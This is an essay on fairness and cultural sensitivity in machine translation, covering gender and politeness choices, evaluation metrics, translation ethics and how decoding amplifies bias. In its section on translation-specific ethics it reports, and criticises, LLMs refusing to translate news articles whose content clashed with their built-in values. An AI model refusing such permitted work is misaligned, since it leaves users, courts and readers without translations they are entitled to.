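# Ethical competence in machine translation: fairness, cultural sensitivity and the responsibilities of developers

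## How machine translation works and where it has to choose

Machine translation is the use of software to convert text or speech from one human language into another. Google Translate, probably the best-known service, started in 2006 with statistical models that counted how often words and short phrases occurred. It switched to neural networks in 2016 and now also uses Google's Gemini models (Yao, *Celebrating 20 years of Google Translate*, 2026). Neural machine translation (NMT) uses a neural network that has learned from examples. The term covers networks that only translate, as well as large language models (LLMs), the general-purpose text generators behind chatbots, when people use them to translate.

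A translation often has to include information that the original lacks. An English writer can mention a doctor without giving the doctor's gender, but a German translator usually has to specify it. When a machine translation system fills in such details over millions of sentences, its choices can favour some people and misdescribe others. Much of the debate about fairness and cultural sensitivity in machine translation starts from such choices, and understanding it requires a rough idea of how a system selects words.

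### From translated sentences to probabilities

A neural network consists of simple units in layers. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives from other units by weights, adds up the results and passes on a new number. To build a dedicated translation system, developers typically begin with random weights and a parallel corpus, which is a collection of millions of sentences with their human translations. They run the source sentences through the network, measure how far its output is from the human translations, and adjust every weight slightly to reduce the error. They repeat this many times, without writing in any rules of grammar. According to *How neural machine translation works* (Pérez-Ortiz, Forcada and Sánchez-Martínez, 2022), the first point to grasp about neural machine translation (NMT) is that it turns translation into operations on numbers.

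The network represents each word as an embedding, a list of hundreds of numbers. Training adjusts these lists until words that have similar meanings or often occur together have similar lists. A mechanism called attention then recalculates each list based on the rest of the sentence. In "Summer is the hottest season of the whole year", an example from Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues, the representation of *season* might draw a quarter of its content from *summer*, a quarter from *season* itself and smaller shares from the other words. *Season* would have a different representation in a sentence about a television series.

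The network then builds the translation from left to right. At each step it computes a probability for every word in its target-language vocabulary (in practice often for fragments of words), given the source sentence and the words it has already produced. The predictive keyboard on a phone works in a similar way, except that it has no source sentence to follow. For a source sentence *x* and a translation made up of the words *y*₁ to *y*ₙ, the probability of the whole is the product of the steps:

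P(y₁ … yₙ | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × P(yₙ | x, y₁ … yₙ₋₁)

The simplest procedure picks the most likely word at each step. Because each word affects the next prediction, an early choice determines much of what follows. Beam search reduces this effect a little by keeping several partial translations, perhaps three, extending each of them, and dropping those with the lowest overall probability.

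To translate "The doctor is late" into Spanish, a system must first choose between *El* and *La*. Once it has written *El*, it will almost certainly continue with *médico* and can no longer write *la doctora*. Suppose the network gives *El* a probability of 70% and *La* 30%. A system that always picks the most likely word will start this sentence with *El* every time, rather than 70% of the time. This is one way a tendency in the training data can become stronger in the translations, an effect researchers call amplification.

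### What changes with large language models

An LLM also produces text step by step from probabilities. Most LLMs use the transformer, an attention-based design that *Translators as Invisible Teachers of AI* (2026) traces to machine translation research. However, their training text differs. Parallel corpora are too small for models of this size, so developers crawl the web for text, most of which has no accompanying translation. Moorkens and Jannet (2026), in *Translation and data ethics*, note that an LLM's ability to translate now seems to emerge from some internal alignment rather than from parallel examples. English also dominates the training text, and made up over 90% of the training data of GPT-3, an early OpenAI model.

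Users can also give an LLM instructions along with the text, such as a request for a formal or informal voice, or a glossary of terms to use. The Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) compares systems each year, and in its call for the latest round, WMT (2026) told participants to expect instructions like these with each text. A system that ignored them would lose marks, as it would for any other translation error.

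Translation systems can also use more context than before. A system that translates one sentence at a time cannot use a *she* in the next paragraph to determine the gender of a doctor in the current one. An LLM can process the whole document, but this does not always improve the translation. A 2025 analysis by Mohammed and Niculae, cited in *Cross-Preference Learning for Sentence-Level and Context-Aware Machine Translation* (2026), found that document-level translation brought inconsistent gains on the features that link sentences.

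LLMs now dominate machine translation. Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task*, evaluated 60 systems. Most of the 36 systems submitted by participants used LLMs, and the best system overall was Gemini 2.5 Pro, a general-purpose model. Human reference translations reached the top group in only six of 15 language pairs, so by the usual standards of quality the best systems rival the human translators. In the same evaluation, however, leading systems were still weak on gender choice and agreement in some language pairs.

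Some newer systems add a second round of selection. *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task* (Wu, Troshin and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which LLMs generate a pool of candidate translations for each passage, and LLMs then compare the candidates in pairs and vote for a winner. A preference for translating doctors as male could enter such a system twice, in the candidates and in the vote.

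### Where the source leaves the answer open

To translate "The doctor called the nurse" into German, a translator has to choose between *der Arzt* and *die Ärztin*, and between *der Pfleger* and *die Pflegerin*. Moorkens and Jannet point out that translating job titles from English into German often requires choosing one of two genders, and that an LLM's choices are biased if they follow the stereotype of the male doctor and the female nurse. Translating into English can also require a choice. Turkish uses the pronoun *o* for both "he" and "she", so anyone translating *O bir doktor* has to choose one of them or use "they".

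Forms of address raise a similar difficulty. In German, "Can you help me?" becomes *Kannst du mir helfen?* to a friend or a child and *Können Sie mir helfen?* to a stranger or an official. Linguists call this the T–V distinction, after the Latin pronouns *tu* and *vos*. A one-line message rarely contains enough context to determine which form is right, and the wrong one can sound insolent or cold.

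Translating kinship terms may require facts that the English writer never thought to include. For "my uncle", a Mandarin speaker would use *bóbo* for a father's elder brother, *shūshu* for a father's younger brother and *jiùjiu* for a mother's brother, and other words for uncles by marriage. In Korean, a man calls his elder brother *hyeong*, while a woman calls hers *oppa*. To translate "my brother", a system would need to know which sibling is older and quite possibly the gender of the speaker, who may not appear in the text.

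These cases differ from plain mistakes. Translating "The doctor finished her shift" with *der Arzt* is a mistake, because the pronoun shows that the doctor is a woman. In "The doctor finished the shift", either German form could be correct, and knowing German better would not help a system choose. A system can avoid the plain mistake by using the evidence in the sentence, but it needs a defensible way to choose when the sentence gives no such evidence.

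When a sentence lacks information needed to translate it, human translators can draw on their knowledge of both cultures or ask for clarification. Carpuat, Asscher and colleagues (2025), in *An Interdisciplinary Approach to Human-Centered Machine Translation*, describe the brief that professionals request or even require from a client, which covers the purpose of the translation, the place of publication and the background of the expected readers. Most people who paste a sentence into a translation app provide none of this. The network must still produce a word at each step, and where the sentence contains no clue, the probabilities reflect whatever was common in the training text.

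An LLM could in principle offer two versions or ask the user for the missing fact. The user can also put that fact in the prompt, but only if they know it is missing. An English speaker who has never heard of *du* and *Sie* has no reason to specify either.

### How researchers score a translation

Evaluators usually look at adequacy (how much of the source's content the translation keeps) and fluency (how well it reads in the target language). Because human evaluation is slow and expensive, developers rely on automatic measures. BLEU counts how many sequences of one to four words in the output also occur in a human reference translation of the same text, and gives a score from 0 to 100%. The similar measure chrF counts sequences of characters, so a correct stem with the wrong ending still gets partial credit. Both match human judgments poorly, according to *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General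 Machine Translation Systems* (2025).

COMET is a neural network trained on human ratings. It uses the source, the output and a reference translation to predict the rating a person would give. Quality estimation works similarly but without a reference, so it can be used on texts that no human has translated. An LLM can also score translations. For *North Small Translate* (2026), a team at the AI company Cohere had the model GPT-5.6 Sol score adequacy and fluency separately, with no reference, and averaged the two scores.

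Researchers check all of these against human evaluation, which increasingly involves marking errors. In Error Span Annotation (ESA), annotators highlight the faulty parts of a translation, grade how serious they are and give an overall score. In Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), a more detailed scheme, they also sort each error by type. Kocmi and colleagues hired professional annotators and used ESA for all but two of the language pairs they evaluated by hand. *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (2026) reports that agreement between annotators is low and varies substantially between annotation schemes, language pairs and subject areas.

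### Who reads the output

Yao writes that more than a billion people use Google to translate around a trillion words each month, in almost 250 languages. Carpuat and colleagues repeat a rough estimate from 2021, based on figures published by Google and Facebook, that machine translation has over a billion users worldwide and that 99.97% of them are not professional translators. That percentage comes from comparing some 333,000 professional translators with a billion users, so it is only an order-of-magnitude estimate, but only a very large error would change the conclusion that most users are not professionals.

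Much of this use is casual, but *Translation in the Hands of Many* (2025) lists healthcare and employment among the settings where machine translation is used now that it has spread beyond professional translators. In a British survey of 2,520 public service professionals, which Carpuat and colleagues summarise, 33% had used machine translation at work. Most of them were in health and social care, but some were in legal, emergency and police services. Few had formal training in it, and many relied on their own devices and on public tools such as Google Translate and ChatGPT.

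A professional who edits machine output will see *der Arzt*, check who the doctor is and correct the word if necessary. Other users mostly cannot, because they don't know one of the two languages. Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Machine Translation Literacy*, tested this with 452 visitors to a language museum in Washington. Participants helped a fictional Spanish speaker retrace her steps to find a lost item. Four times they read a Spanish message with an English translation, rated the translation, and chose which of two pictures showed the place she meant. Two of the four translations contained errors. In one, *Pisé letras y señales de muchos idiomas* ("I stepped on letters and signs of many languages") was translated as "Write letters and signs of many languages", which suggested a wall of sticky notes instead of a floor with writing on it.

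Visitors with good Spanish noticed every type of error. Those with some Spanish noticed clumsy English but missed changes of meaning. Those with no Spanish noticed no errors, not even faults in the English that native speakers had caught when the researchers tried out the material. When an error changed the meaning enough to matter, people with little or no Spanish chose the wrong picture more often. Only 63 people had no Spanish, and the researchers created the errors deliberately, so the study cannot show how often this happens in ordinary use. It still offers a useful explanation, which is that many of these visitors had no way to assess the translation, rather than assuming it was right.

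The choices that concern fairness are harder to catch than the errors in the museum, because *der Arzt* and *du* are both correct German. Someone who uses a translation app to write to a German official cannot see that the message is too familiar. An official who takes offence at the *du* may not know that software produced it, and may well blame the sender. Carpuat and colleagues cite experiments on conversations through machine translation in which people misread their partner's intent, or could not tell whether a misunderstanding came from the person or the machine.

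## What ethical competence means for a translation system

A translation system can write flawless German and still translate every "doctor" as the masculine *der Arzt*, so fluency does not show whether it chooses well between that and the feminine *die Ärztin*. *Advancing AI with Integrity* (Kimera, Kim and Choi, 2024) sets out to investigate "the ethical competence of AI models in NMT" and the duties of their developers.

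The researchers drew on a literature review and four projects of their own. In one, they built a parallel corpus for English and Luganda, a language of Uganda, and trained transformer models on it. In another, they sped up the training of translation models by grouping sentences of similar length. The other two projects had little to do with translation. The researchers trained a model to grade the severity of depression in Reddit posts, and adapted a language model to social media text in English and Luganda. Their results mostly describe problems they ran into and what they did about them, or would advise others to do.

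Kimera and colleagues arrange these duties by stage of development. When collecting data, developers should check licences, remove anything that identifies users, and look for varied sources, because the text available in a small language may be little more than the Bible. When labelling it, they should have people review the labels that a model has assigned. They should also clean text carefully, since deleting the number from "I am 1200kms away from the destination" removes the point of the sentence. In training, they should watch for unbalanced data and split words in a way that suits Luganda as well as English. At publication, they should weigh openness against privacy, and the researchers themselves withheld the data from their depression study. Some of the advice, such as not sending one article to two journals at once, applies to research in any field. Because these duties concern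 how developers work, a team could follow all of them and still release a system that stereotypes doctors, which only a test of its translations would show.

Kimera and colleagues also draw on Genesis 1:28, in which God gives humans dominion over the earth. They read the verse as bringing accountability along with authority, which makes developers stewards of what they build. A secular reader can also hold that people who control how a thing is made should answer for its effects. The researchers' slogan for this idea is "Blame is to human, not the Model". Yet in a part of the paper presented as points for discussion, they put the human share of responsibility at "arguably up to 80%", which fits badly with a slogan that leaves the model no blame. They offer no data for this figure and do not explain who or what would carry the other 20%. They also do not define ethical competence or measure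 it in any system, so its meaning has to come from another source.

### What human translators learn

Teachers of translation also use the term, for something students can practise, but the idea is not well developed there either. In a review of Tipton's guide to teaching translation ethics, Sales Salvador quotes Tipton's judgment that ethical competence "remains under-theorised and under-investigated", even as it becomes more prominent in frameworks such as the one for European master's degrees in translation.

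Ramírez-Polo and Vargas-Sierra (2023), in *Translation Technology and Ethical Competence*, examined the syllabuses of about 30 university courses on translation technology. Their categories for what the courses teach include ergonomics and the history of computing, but not ethics. To fill the gap, they propose exercises in which students identify the ethical issues in a case study, try to foresee others, compare opposing approaches, examine their own position and select the best solution. Most of this concerns the use of technology, such as what happens to a client's text after a translator uploads it, but the same steps also suit a choice between two words.

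Professional rules also require translators to refuse some work. Under *La Charte du traducteur* (1963), the charter of the International Federation of Translators (FIT), translators must not accept work in fields beyond their competence, and must refuse to give a text an interpretation they do not approve of. Every translation is also their "sole responsibility", whatever their contract with the client.

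Suppose a translator receives an English job reference that calls Dr Novak "an excellent colleague". German uses *Kollege* for a man and *Kollegin* for a woman, and the letter doesn't indicate which applies. A competent translator notices this, which most users of a translation app could not do. She considers how a wrong guess would harm the applicant and asks the client. If the client doesn't answer, she can write that working with Dr Novak is excellent (*Die Zusammenarbeit mit Dr. Novak ist hervorragend*), which is slightly stiff but avoids specifying gender, and explain her choice. If the letter contained a page of surgical detail that she didn't understand, she should decline the job.

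### Three ethics and one date

Translators who notice the same problem and weigh it carefully can still reach different answers, because they disagree about whom or what a translation should serve. Carpuat and colleagues describe three influential positions. For Newmark, an ethical translation represents the precise meaning and form of the original, whatever the circumstances. For Holz-Mänttäri, it follows the instructions of whoever requested it, even if the result is only inspired by the source. Robinson and others see translation as a way to challenge social and political inequality, which can mean refusing to translate a text.

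Chesterman (2018), in *Translation ethics*, discusses the case of Stefan Moster, who translated a Finnish novel by Arto Paasilinna into German. In the story, set in Finland's pagan past, a semi-divine hero is born on April 20 to save the country from Christianity. Many German readers would know that April 20 was Hitler's birthday and might take the novel for neo-Nazi propaganda, so Moster changed the date to April 19. He told the German publisher but not the author, who might have said no, and he later explained the decision in print.

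The change looks wrong on Newmark's view, since the book says April 20. Under an ethics of service, the translator would ask the publisher, who might want to avoid a scandal or might want an exact text. A translator concerned with social justice would have good reason to change the date, and one who believed the novel really carried a Nazi message would have reason to refuse the whole book. Chesterman defends Moster by pointing to the likely consequences. He argues that the possible harm outweighed both exactness and consultation with the author, and that the change served long-term relations between cultures, which the translation scholar Anthony Pym treats as the aim of the profession. But Chesterman also wonders why Moster did not simply write "in the spring". April 20 is also Paasilinna's birthday, so the change may have removed a private joke.

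FIT's charter requires translators to render "exactly the idea and form of the original", but also allows whatever adaptation is needed to make the deeper meaning felt in another country, so it leaves open how far a translator may depart from the original. Chesterman observes that professional codes mostly reflect the ideal of fidelity and do not seem to condone translators who intervene.

*ETHICA-MT* (Asscher, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) presents a set of translation scenarios in six languages in which ethical approaches conflict, and finds that current LLMs also predominantly default to faithful representation of the source. That is a sensible default for a tool whose users mostly cannot check its output. Moster could justify a false date because he told the publisher, but a translation app that changed the date of a hospital appointment without telling the user would be dangerous. However,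 fidelity gives little guidance on what the source leaves out. The English letter about Dr Novak does not specify a gender, so both *Kollege* and *Kollegin* add information.

### Does translation need its own ethics?

General principles for AI do little to help developers avoid these disputes. Governments, companies and universities have published a great many, most commonly beneficence, non-maleficence, autonomy, justice and explicability. Few people would reject any of these, but they give little guidance on how to translate a date in a novel. The translation scholar Omri Asscher argues for an ethics specific to translation, and *The relationship between professional and general ethics in generative AI* (Asscher and Musolesi, 2026) develops the case for several professions. Translators have argued for centuries over what they owe to authors, clients and readers, and those arguments deal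 with the decisions that a translation system has to make.

Translation ethics supports keeping a threat intact when a court needs the message in another language, because the reader relies on the translator to find out what somebody else wrote. The judge has to know how serious the threat was, and a softened version could harm the person who received it. A general instruction to avoid harmful content might favour softening the threat.

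This conflict is more likely with LLMs than with older systems, which only translated and had no separate rules about acceptable content. An LLM uses the same weights to translate, write code and give medical advice, so training meant to stop it from producing harmful text can also affect its translations. In *Discrimination, Bias & Western Utopia In LLM-Based Machine Translation*, the GDELT Project, which monitors news around the world, describes LLMs that refused to translate news articles because the content conflicted with their built-in values. It argues that such refusals increase the harms they are supposed to reduce. Human translators may refuse work too, but they normally know who wants the translation and why. Refusing to translate a report of a massacre because the report is violent shows very little judgment and should not count as evidence of competence.

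Ethical competence cannot consist only of a professional ethics for translators. Asscher and Musolesi give the example of an inciting and misogynistic source text, where fidelity to the text conflicts with broader moral aims. They quote an earlier work in which Chesterman held that any professional ethic "must be subservient to more general or universal ethics", because a profession is only one part of society. Pym proposed a "regional" ethics for translators that makes no pronouncements about humanity at large. Asscher and Musolesi do not take a side. In their account, a system may always put general ethics first, always put professional ethics first, or compromise between the two, and researchers can find out which by studying its output.

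Asscher's position seems more useful for most translation choices. General ethics can set outer limits, such as whether to translate instructions for an attack, but it does not determine how to address a stranger in German. A developer who relied on general ethics alone would build a system that refuses too much and still guesses people's gender.

### The argument from understanding

Some people would object that none of this can apply to software. Kimera and colleagues hold that moral decisions depend on consciousness and intent, while neural networks have only mathematical functions, learned patterns and training data. Spelled out, the argument might run as follows:

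1. Handling a moral choice competently means acting for moral reasons, as opposed to happening on an acceptable answer.
2. To act for a moral reason, one must understand what is at stake and intend to respond to it.
3. A neural network neither understands nor intends anything.
4. So no translation system can be ethically competent.

It is harder than it looks to show that networks understand nothing. Kimera and colleagues point out that ChatGPT can give different answers to the same moral question, but this is largely because chatbots pick words partly at random. If the software always picked the most likely word, the answers would be much more stable, and nobody would conclude that the model had begun to understand. They also cite a study in which GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, identified the key issues in medical dilemmas but misapplied some moral principles, which is evidence of patchy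 ability in a model that is now old. A network only does arithmetic, but that does not settle the question, because a cell-by-cell description of a brain would not include understanding either. Philosophers still disagree about this, and evidence about translations is unlikely to resolve it.

It is also doubtful that competent people always act on a reason they have in mind. An experienced translator may avoid gendered job titles out of habit, because her first employer's style guide required it. A defender of the argument can reply that she could give the reason if somebody asked. So can an LLM, although its explanation may have played no part in producing the translation. (People's explanations of their own choices are not always accurate either.)

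The weakest point is the requirement that competence involve moral reasons. Motives matter when we decide whether someone deserves praise or blame, but a patient who needs a consent form translated is concerned with whether the translation will be accurate and respectful. Similarly, chess programs play extremely well even though they have no wish to win.

The defender has a better reply, which is that reasons matter because they carry over to new cases. Someone who understands why calling a woman *Kollege* is hurtful will handle a sentence she has never seen, while a system that has only learned a pattern may fail when the wording changes. This is a serious worry, and researchers can investigate it by changing the wording. It supports harder tests, but does not show that every system must fail them.

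Ethical competence here means a system's demonstrated ability to handle morally significant translation choices well. It does not imply that the system is a moral agent, which could be guilty or owe an apology. *Ethics and machine translation* (Moorkens, 2022) draws a related distinction between implicit and explicit ethical agents. In an implicit agent, the ethical decisions are part of the design. For example, Google decided in 2020 to show both a feminine and a masculine translation for certain languages, and the software carried out that decision. An explicit agent would process information about each situation and determine the best course of action for itself. Moorkens judged that technology had not reached that level.

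LLMs have made that judgment less clear-cut, since they can discuss the circumstances of a particular text and adapt a translation to them. Asscher and Musolesi find that LLMs exhibit "some form of ethical agency", meaning that their output puts one ethical priority ahead of another. Asscher and Musolesi still regard human professionals as the source of moral and legal accountability. A system could pass every test of competence without being able to take "sole responsibility" for a translation in the sense of FIT's charter. Kimera and colleagues' slogan is right in that respect, although how to divide the blame among the people involved is a separate question.

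### What can be tested

Researchers can check whether a translation system detects open choices, chooses defensibly, and signals uncertainty, as a competent translator would. They have to rely on this behaviour because they cannot observe the system weighing an issue.

Pairs of nearly identical sentences, such as "The doctor finished her shift" and "The doctor finished the shift", can help test whether a system detects when the source text leaves a choice open. A system that uses the masculine *der Arzt* for both has missed the clue in *her*. One that uses the feminine *die Ärztin* for the first and only *der Arzt* for the second has used the clue, but has given no sign of detecting that the second sentence lacks one. To pass, it would have to handle the second sentence in a way that reflects the missing information, perhaps by offering two versions or rewording the sentence.

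**Choosing defensibly.** Since translators disagree, a test can require consistency but not a single right answer. Many German speakers use masculine job titles for people of unknown gender, and a system that follows this convention for doctors should follow it for nurses too. If it writes *der Arzt* but switches to the feminine *die Pflegerin* when the English gives no clue about either person's gender, it is following a stereotype, which none of the three ethics justifies. The stereotype adds information that is not in the source, nobody requested it, and it reinforces an inequality.

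Asscher and Musolesi recommend testing a system on a series of slightly different scenarios to find the point at which its behaviour changes. Their example is an AI legal adviser that keeps a client's secret until the secret reveals a serious enough threat to someone else. For translation, evaluators could use a series of increasingly vicious insults and record where the system begins to soften them.

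They also suggest a way to put a number on the result. The evaluator specifies how often an ideal system would take each possible action, and compares this with what the real system does, for example by using the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

D(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(a) × ln [P(a) / Q(a)]

P(a) is the ideal share of action *a*, Q(a) is the system's actual share, and the sum is over all actions. A score of 0 means a perfect match. Suppose that for doctors of unknown gender the evaluator wants both forms 90% of the time, the masculine alone 5% and the feminine alone 5%. A system that gives the masculine alone 90% of the time and each of the other two answers 5% of the time scores about 2.46. If it improves to 50% both forms, 45% masculine and 5% feminine, its score falls to about 0.42.

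The formula looks more objective than it is, because the score depends on the evaluator's ideal. An evaluator who regarded the masculine as normal German usage and wanted it 90% of the time would give the original system a perfect score of 0 and conclude that the intended improvement had made it worse. Asscher and Musolesi acknowledge that the evaluator's benchmark is subjective. Anyone who publishes such a score should therefore also publish the ideal used to calculate it.

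Another way to test whether a system can choose between ethical approaches is to name one in the prompt and see whether the system follows it. In ETHICA-MT, Asscher and colleagues found that models varied in how well they followed the named approach over others. They also found the models' ethical stances hard to evaluate, either automatically or by hand.

**Signalling uncertainty.** A system can offer alternatives, add a note or ask a question. This corresponds to the human translator's duty to consult the client or decline, and it matters most to users who cannot read the output. But a system that asked about every sentence, including "The doctor finished her shift", could score perfectly on open sentences, and people would soon stop reading its questions. A fair test therefore needs to measure both the share of open choices that the system flags and the share of settled ones that it flags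 needlessly. How many needless questions are tolerable depends on the text. A doctor translating a consent form might accept several, while a tourist translating a menu would probably accept none.

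## How translation errors reproduce cultural bias

When an English sentence doesn't specify a doctor's gender, the masculine *der Arzt* is an acceptable German translation, since the doctor may well be a man. But if a translation app makes this choice in every such sentence, it presents all of these doctors as men. Checking the sentences one at a time would not reveal this pattern, because each is acceptable on its own. Politeness, idioms and the names of dishes raise similar problems, and a set of passable translations can misrepresent a whole culture.

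### When a pattern counts as bias

An error is a fault in a single translation. Translating "The doctor finished her shift" with the masculine *der Arzt* is an error even if the system never repeats it. *Gender Bias in Machine Translation* (Savoldi, Gaido and colleagues, 2021) draws on Friedman and Nissenbaum's older definition of bias in computer systems, under which a biased system "systematically and unfairly discriminates" against certain individuals or groups in favour of others. Bias therefore requires a pattern, a group that the pattern disadvantages, and a reason to consider this unfair. A system that often drops commas is not biased in this sense, because the pattern disadvantages no particular group.

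Translation errors amount to a bias if they affect one group more than another, for example if a system overlooks *her* more often than *his*. Choices between valid translations can be biased in the same way. *Generating Gender Alternatives in Machine Translation* (2024) attributes the bias to giving users only one of several valid translations, with no way to pick another. Developers would not remove that bias by correcting errors alone.

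Bhandari (2025), in *On The Conceptualization and Societal Impact of Cross-Cultural Bias*, surveyed 20 recent papers on cultural bias in language technology and concluded that this literature fails to define bias accurately or to identify the people it affects. According to Bhandari's own summaries, many of the papers do offer some definition, but several define bias only as a model scoring lower on non-Western material. A lower score may well be a sign of bias, but researchers still need to work out whom it harms and how.

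### Harm from portrayal and harm from poor service

Representational harm comes from how a text portrays a group. Savoldi and colleagues divide it into under-representation, such as turning most of the women in a text into men, and stereotyping, such as using a feminine form for "teacher" but a masculine one for "lecturer". It can affect people who have never used the translation system, because the system's output shapes what readers think of them.

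Allocative harm occurs when some people get fewer resources or opportunities, or worse service, than others. Savoldi and colleagues give the example of a woman who translates her biography and has to correct masculine forms in the output, which a man could use as it is. If she can't read the target language, she may send out a biography that describes her as a man, so she is misrepresented as well as badly served.

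Cultural bias can also do both kinds of harm at once. Suppose a Ghanaian caterer has a menu translated from Twi into English, and the system translates both *nkatenkwan* (groundnut soup) and *abenkwan* (palm-nut soup) as "soup". English readers get a poor idea of Ghanaian cooking, and the caterer may lose customers to a French restaurant whose menu the same system translated with a distinct name for each dish. A researcher could show the first harm by comparing the menus, but showing the second would require evidence about the caterer's business, which is much harder to get.

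### How 70% becomes 100%

A translation system can amplify gender bias in its training data if it always picks the likelier form. Suppose 70% of the references to doctors in the training data are masculine, and the model translates 1,000 sentences about doctors that don't indicate gender. In each sentence, it assigns a probability of 70% to the masculine form and 30% to the feminine. If the system always picks the likelier form, it makes all 1,000 doctors masculine.

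A system can instead sample, which means drawing a form at random according to its probability. It would then write about 700 masculine and 300 feminine forms, give or take 30. Many systems sample at a reduced "temperature", a setting *T* that favours likely words more strongly. With two options, a probability *p* becomes:

p′ = p^(1/T) / [p^(1/T) + (1 − p)^(1/T)]

For *p* = 0.7 and *T* = 0.5, this gives 0.49 / (0.49 + 0.09), so the system would write about 845 masculine forms. As *T* approaches 0, the number approaches 1,000 again.

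Roberts, Liang and colleagues (2020), in *Decoding and Diversity in Machine Translation*, measured the effect in translations from German into English. They compared sampling with beam search, which looks for the most likely translation overall. Where the human translator had written "she", the sampling system did so 35% of the time and the beam-search system only 4%. However, to give both systems the same BLEU score, they trained the beam-search model for only a third of one pass through the training data, so some of the gap may come from how little training it had.

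Their results for fully trained models are better evidence. In translations into German, beam search produced a larger share of the pronoun *sie* than sampling did. *Sie* can mean "she", "they" or, with a capital, "you", so it is more common in German text than *er* ("he"). In translations into English, beam search favoured masculine pronouns, which are more common there. Beam search seems to exaggerate whatever is frequent, and in most text about doctors the masculine is more frequent. *To Diverge or Not to Diverge* (2024) finds a similar preference for the most common sentence structures, and treats it as a separate problem from bias in the data.

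Sampling is a poor remedy, though. It lowered the BLEU score of Roberts and colleagues' fully trained model by 14 points. It also leaves the original 70% in place and chooses each doctor's gender at random, so the same doctor could be a man in one sentence and a woman in the next.

In some models, sampling words instead of always picking the likeliest one would barely change the totals. *Who Gets Unmasked?* (2026) reports that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small LLM, gave its stories a female protagonist 78.6% of the time with ordinary sampling and 81.7% when it always picked the likeliest word. The model probably gave one gender almost all the probability for each prompt, so the variation came from differences between prompts. A translation model could likewise use the masculine in 70% of 1,000 sentences by giving it almost all the probability in 700 and giving the feminine almost all the probability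 in the 300 that mention children. Sampling would then change almost nothing, and the stereotype would remain. To find out whether a model behaves this way, developers need to check the probabilities for individual sentences as well as the totals.

Context helps more when it is available. Suppose the surrounding text reveals the doctor's gender in 400 of the 1,000 cases, and half of those doctors are women. A system that used every clue and otherwise chose the more likely masculine form would write 200 feminine and 800 masculine forms, including all 600 cases without clues. Context can also mislead. Savoldi and colleagues describe a test in which adding "pretty" to "baker" made systems more likely to use the feminine form.

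Measuring amplification requires comparing a system's output with its training data, which outsiders usually cannot inspect, so some researchers use employment statistics instead. Murillo, Perez-de-Viñaspre and Perez (2026), in *Gender Bias in MT for a Genderless Language*, found that current systems, including GPT-5, favoured masculine forms when translating gender-neutral Basque job titles, even for housekeepers, 96.5% of whom are women in the Basque Country. The systems therefore exaggerate the male share of the workforce, although their training text may do so too. *ConGA* (2026) warns that biased translations may also end up in the training data of later models. In the example above, the 1,000 translations would give a later model no examples of the feminine form.

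### One-sided data and the influence of English

Training text reflects who got to speak and write. Savoldi and colleagues cite figures showing that women speak only 30% of the sentences in Europarl, a collection of European Parliament debates often used to train translation systems. They also mention a search of English text that found 155 phrases such as "female doctor" or "lady doctor" but only 14 instances of "male doctor". A network trained on such text could learn that a plain "doctor" is a man, and balancing the number of male and female speakers would not fix this.

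*Cross-Lingual Consensus* (2026) summarises research in which LLMs mostly reflected Western values, did worse in languages further from English, and sometimes gave a correct cultural fact in the local language but not in English. Translation depends on conveying such facts. In *Culture-Aware Machine Translation in Large Language Models*, Yuan, Ye and colleagues (2026) found a gap between recognising cultural knowledge and using it correctly in a translation. More data about a culture may therefore not be enough to prevent translation errors.

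A model can also fill gaps with whatever is most common in its training data. *Mitigating Cultural Bias in LLMs via Multi-Agent Cultural Debate* (2026) describes an experiment in which LLMs wrote about various topics. When the prompt named no culture, the results most resembled Western ones. Descriptions of non-Western cultures were also far more likely to include the word "traditional". The models were composing text, so this does not show that they add "traditional" to translations. If one did, a reviewer could easily catch it by checking the source for the word.

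English can influence a translation even between two other languages. When a system has few examples for a language pair, developers may have it translate into English first and then into the target language. *On the Integration of Linguistic Features into Statistical and Neural Machine Translation* (2020) gives the example of a Bulgarian woman's sentence *Щастлива съм* ("I am happy"), which Google's system translated into French with the masculine *heureux*, although the Bulgarian adjective is feminine and French also has a feminine form. The system probably went through the English "I am happy", which does not show gender. *Gender Lost In Translation* (2023) notes that this loss is harmless in a genderless target language such as Hungarian but matters a great deal in French or Italian.

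Politeness can be lost in the same way. French *vous* and German *Sie* are both polite, but if a system translates *Pouvez-vous m'aider ?* into German through the English "Can you help me?", the English doesn't show that the French writer chose the polite form, and the German could use either *Sie* or the informal *du*.

LLMs can translate directly, but they may still copy the source's phrasing too closely, a fault known as translationese. *Lost in Literalism* (2025) reports substantial translationese in over 40% of translations by GPT-4, now an old model. It attributes much of this to the training stage in which developers show a model example translations, which seems to teach the model to translate literally rather than naturally. The study covered English into Chinese and German into English, so the odd phrasing did not always come from English. But when people mostly translate out of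 English, translationese mostly spreads English phrasing into other languages.

### Politeness that drifts towards the middle

An accurate translation can still change how polite the writer seems. *Towards Style Alignment in Cross-Cultural Translation* (Havaldar, Stein and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an American student who calls her professor by his first name. She means to be polite, but a Japanese reader may find the translated message slightly rude.

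To measure such changes, Havaldar and colleagues used texts that native speakers had rated for politeness, intimacy or formality. The politeness texts were exchanges between Wikipedia editors in English, Spanish, Japanese and Chinese. On a scale from 0 to 1, "This has already been debated to death" scored 0.024 and "Oh I believe this was already debated!" scored 0.465. The researchers trained a separate model for each language to predict the ratings, then used these models to score each text before and after translation. They calculated the correlation between the two sets of scores, which would be 1 if they rose and fell together perfectly. Google Translate had the highest average correlation, at 0.58. Results were generally worst for translations into Japanese, Chinese and Brazilian Portuguese.

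Translations also clustered around neutral. The spread (standard deviation) of politeness scores was 0.20 for texts by Japanese editors but only 0.09 for English texts translated into Japanese. For Chinese it fell from 0.20 to 0.13, and for Spanish from 0.23 to 0.17. Part of this may be because the English editors varied less in politeness to begin with, or because scoring models tend to give middling scores when their predictions are uncertain. Neither seems likely to explain why the spread fell by over half for Japanese but only about a quarter for Spanish, since both sets of translations came from English. If the difference is real, it meets the definition of a bias, because people who write to Japanese readers get a worse service.

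Machine translation can greatly change the tone of a single message. One irritated Japanese message scored 0.25 for politeness, but GPT-4's English version scored 0.57. An English-speaking reader would probably not notice that the writer was annoyed.

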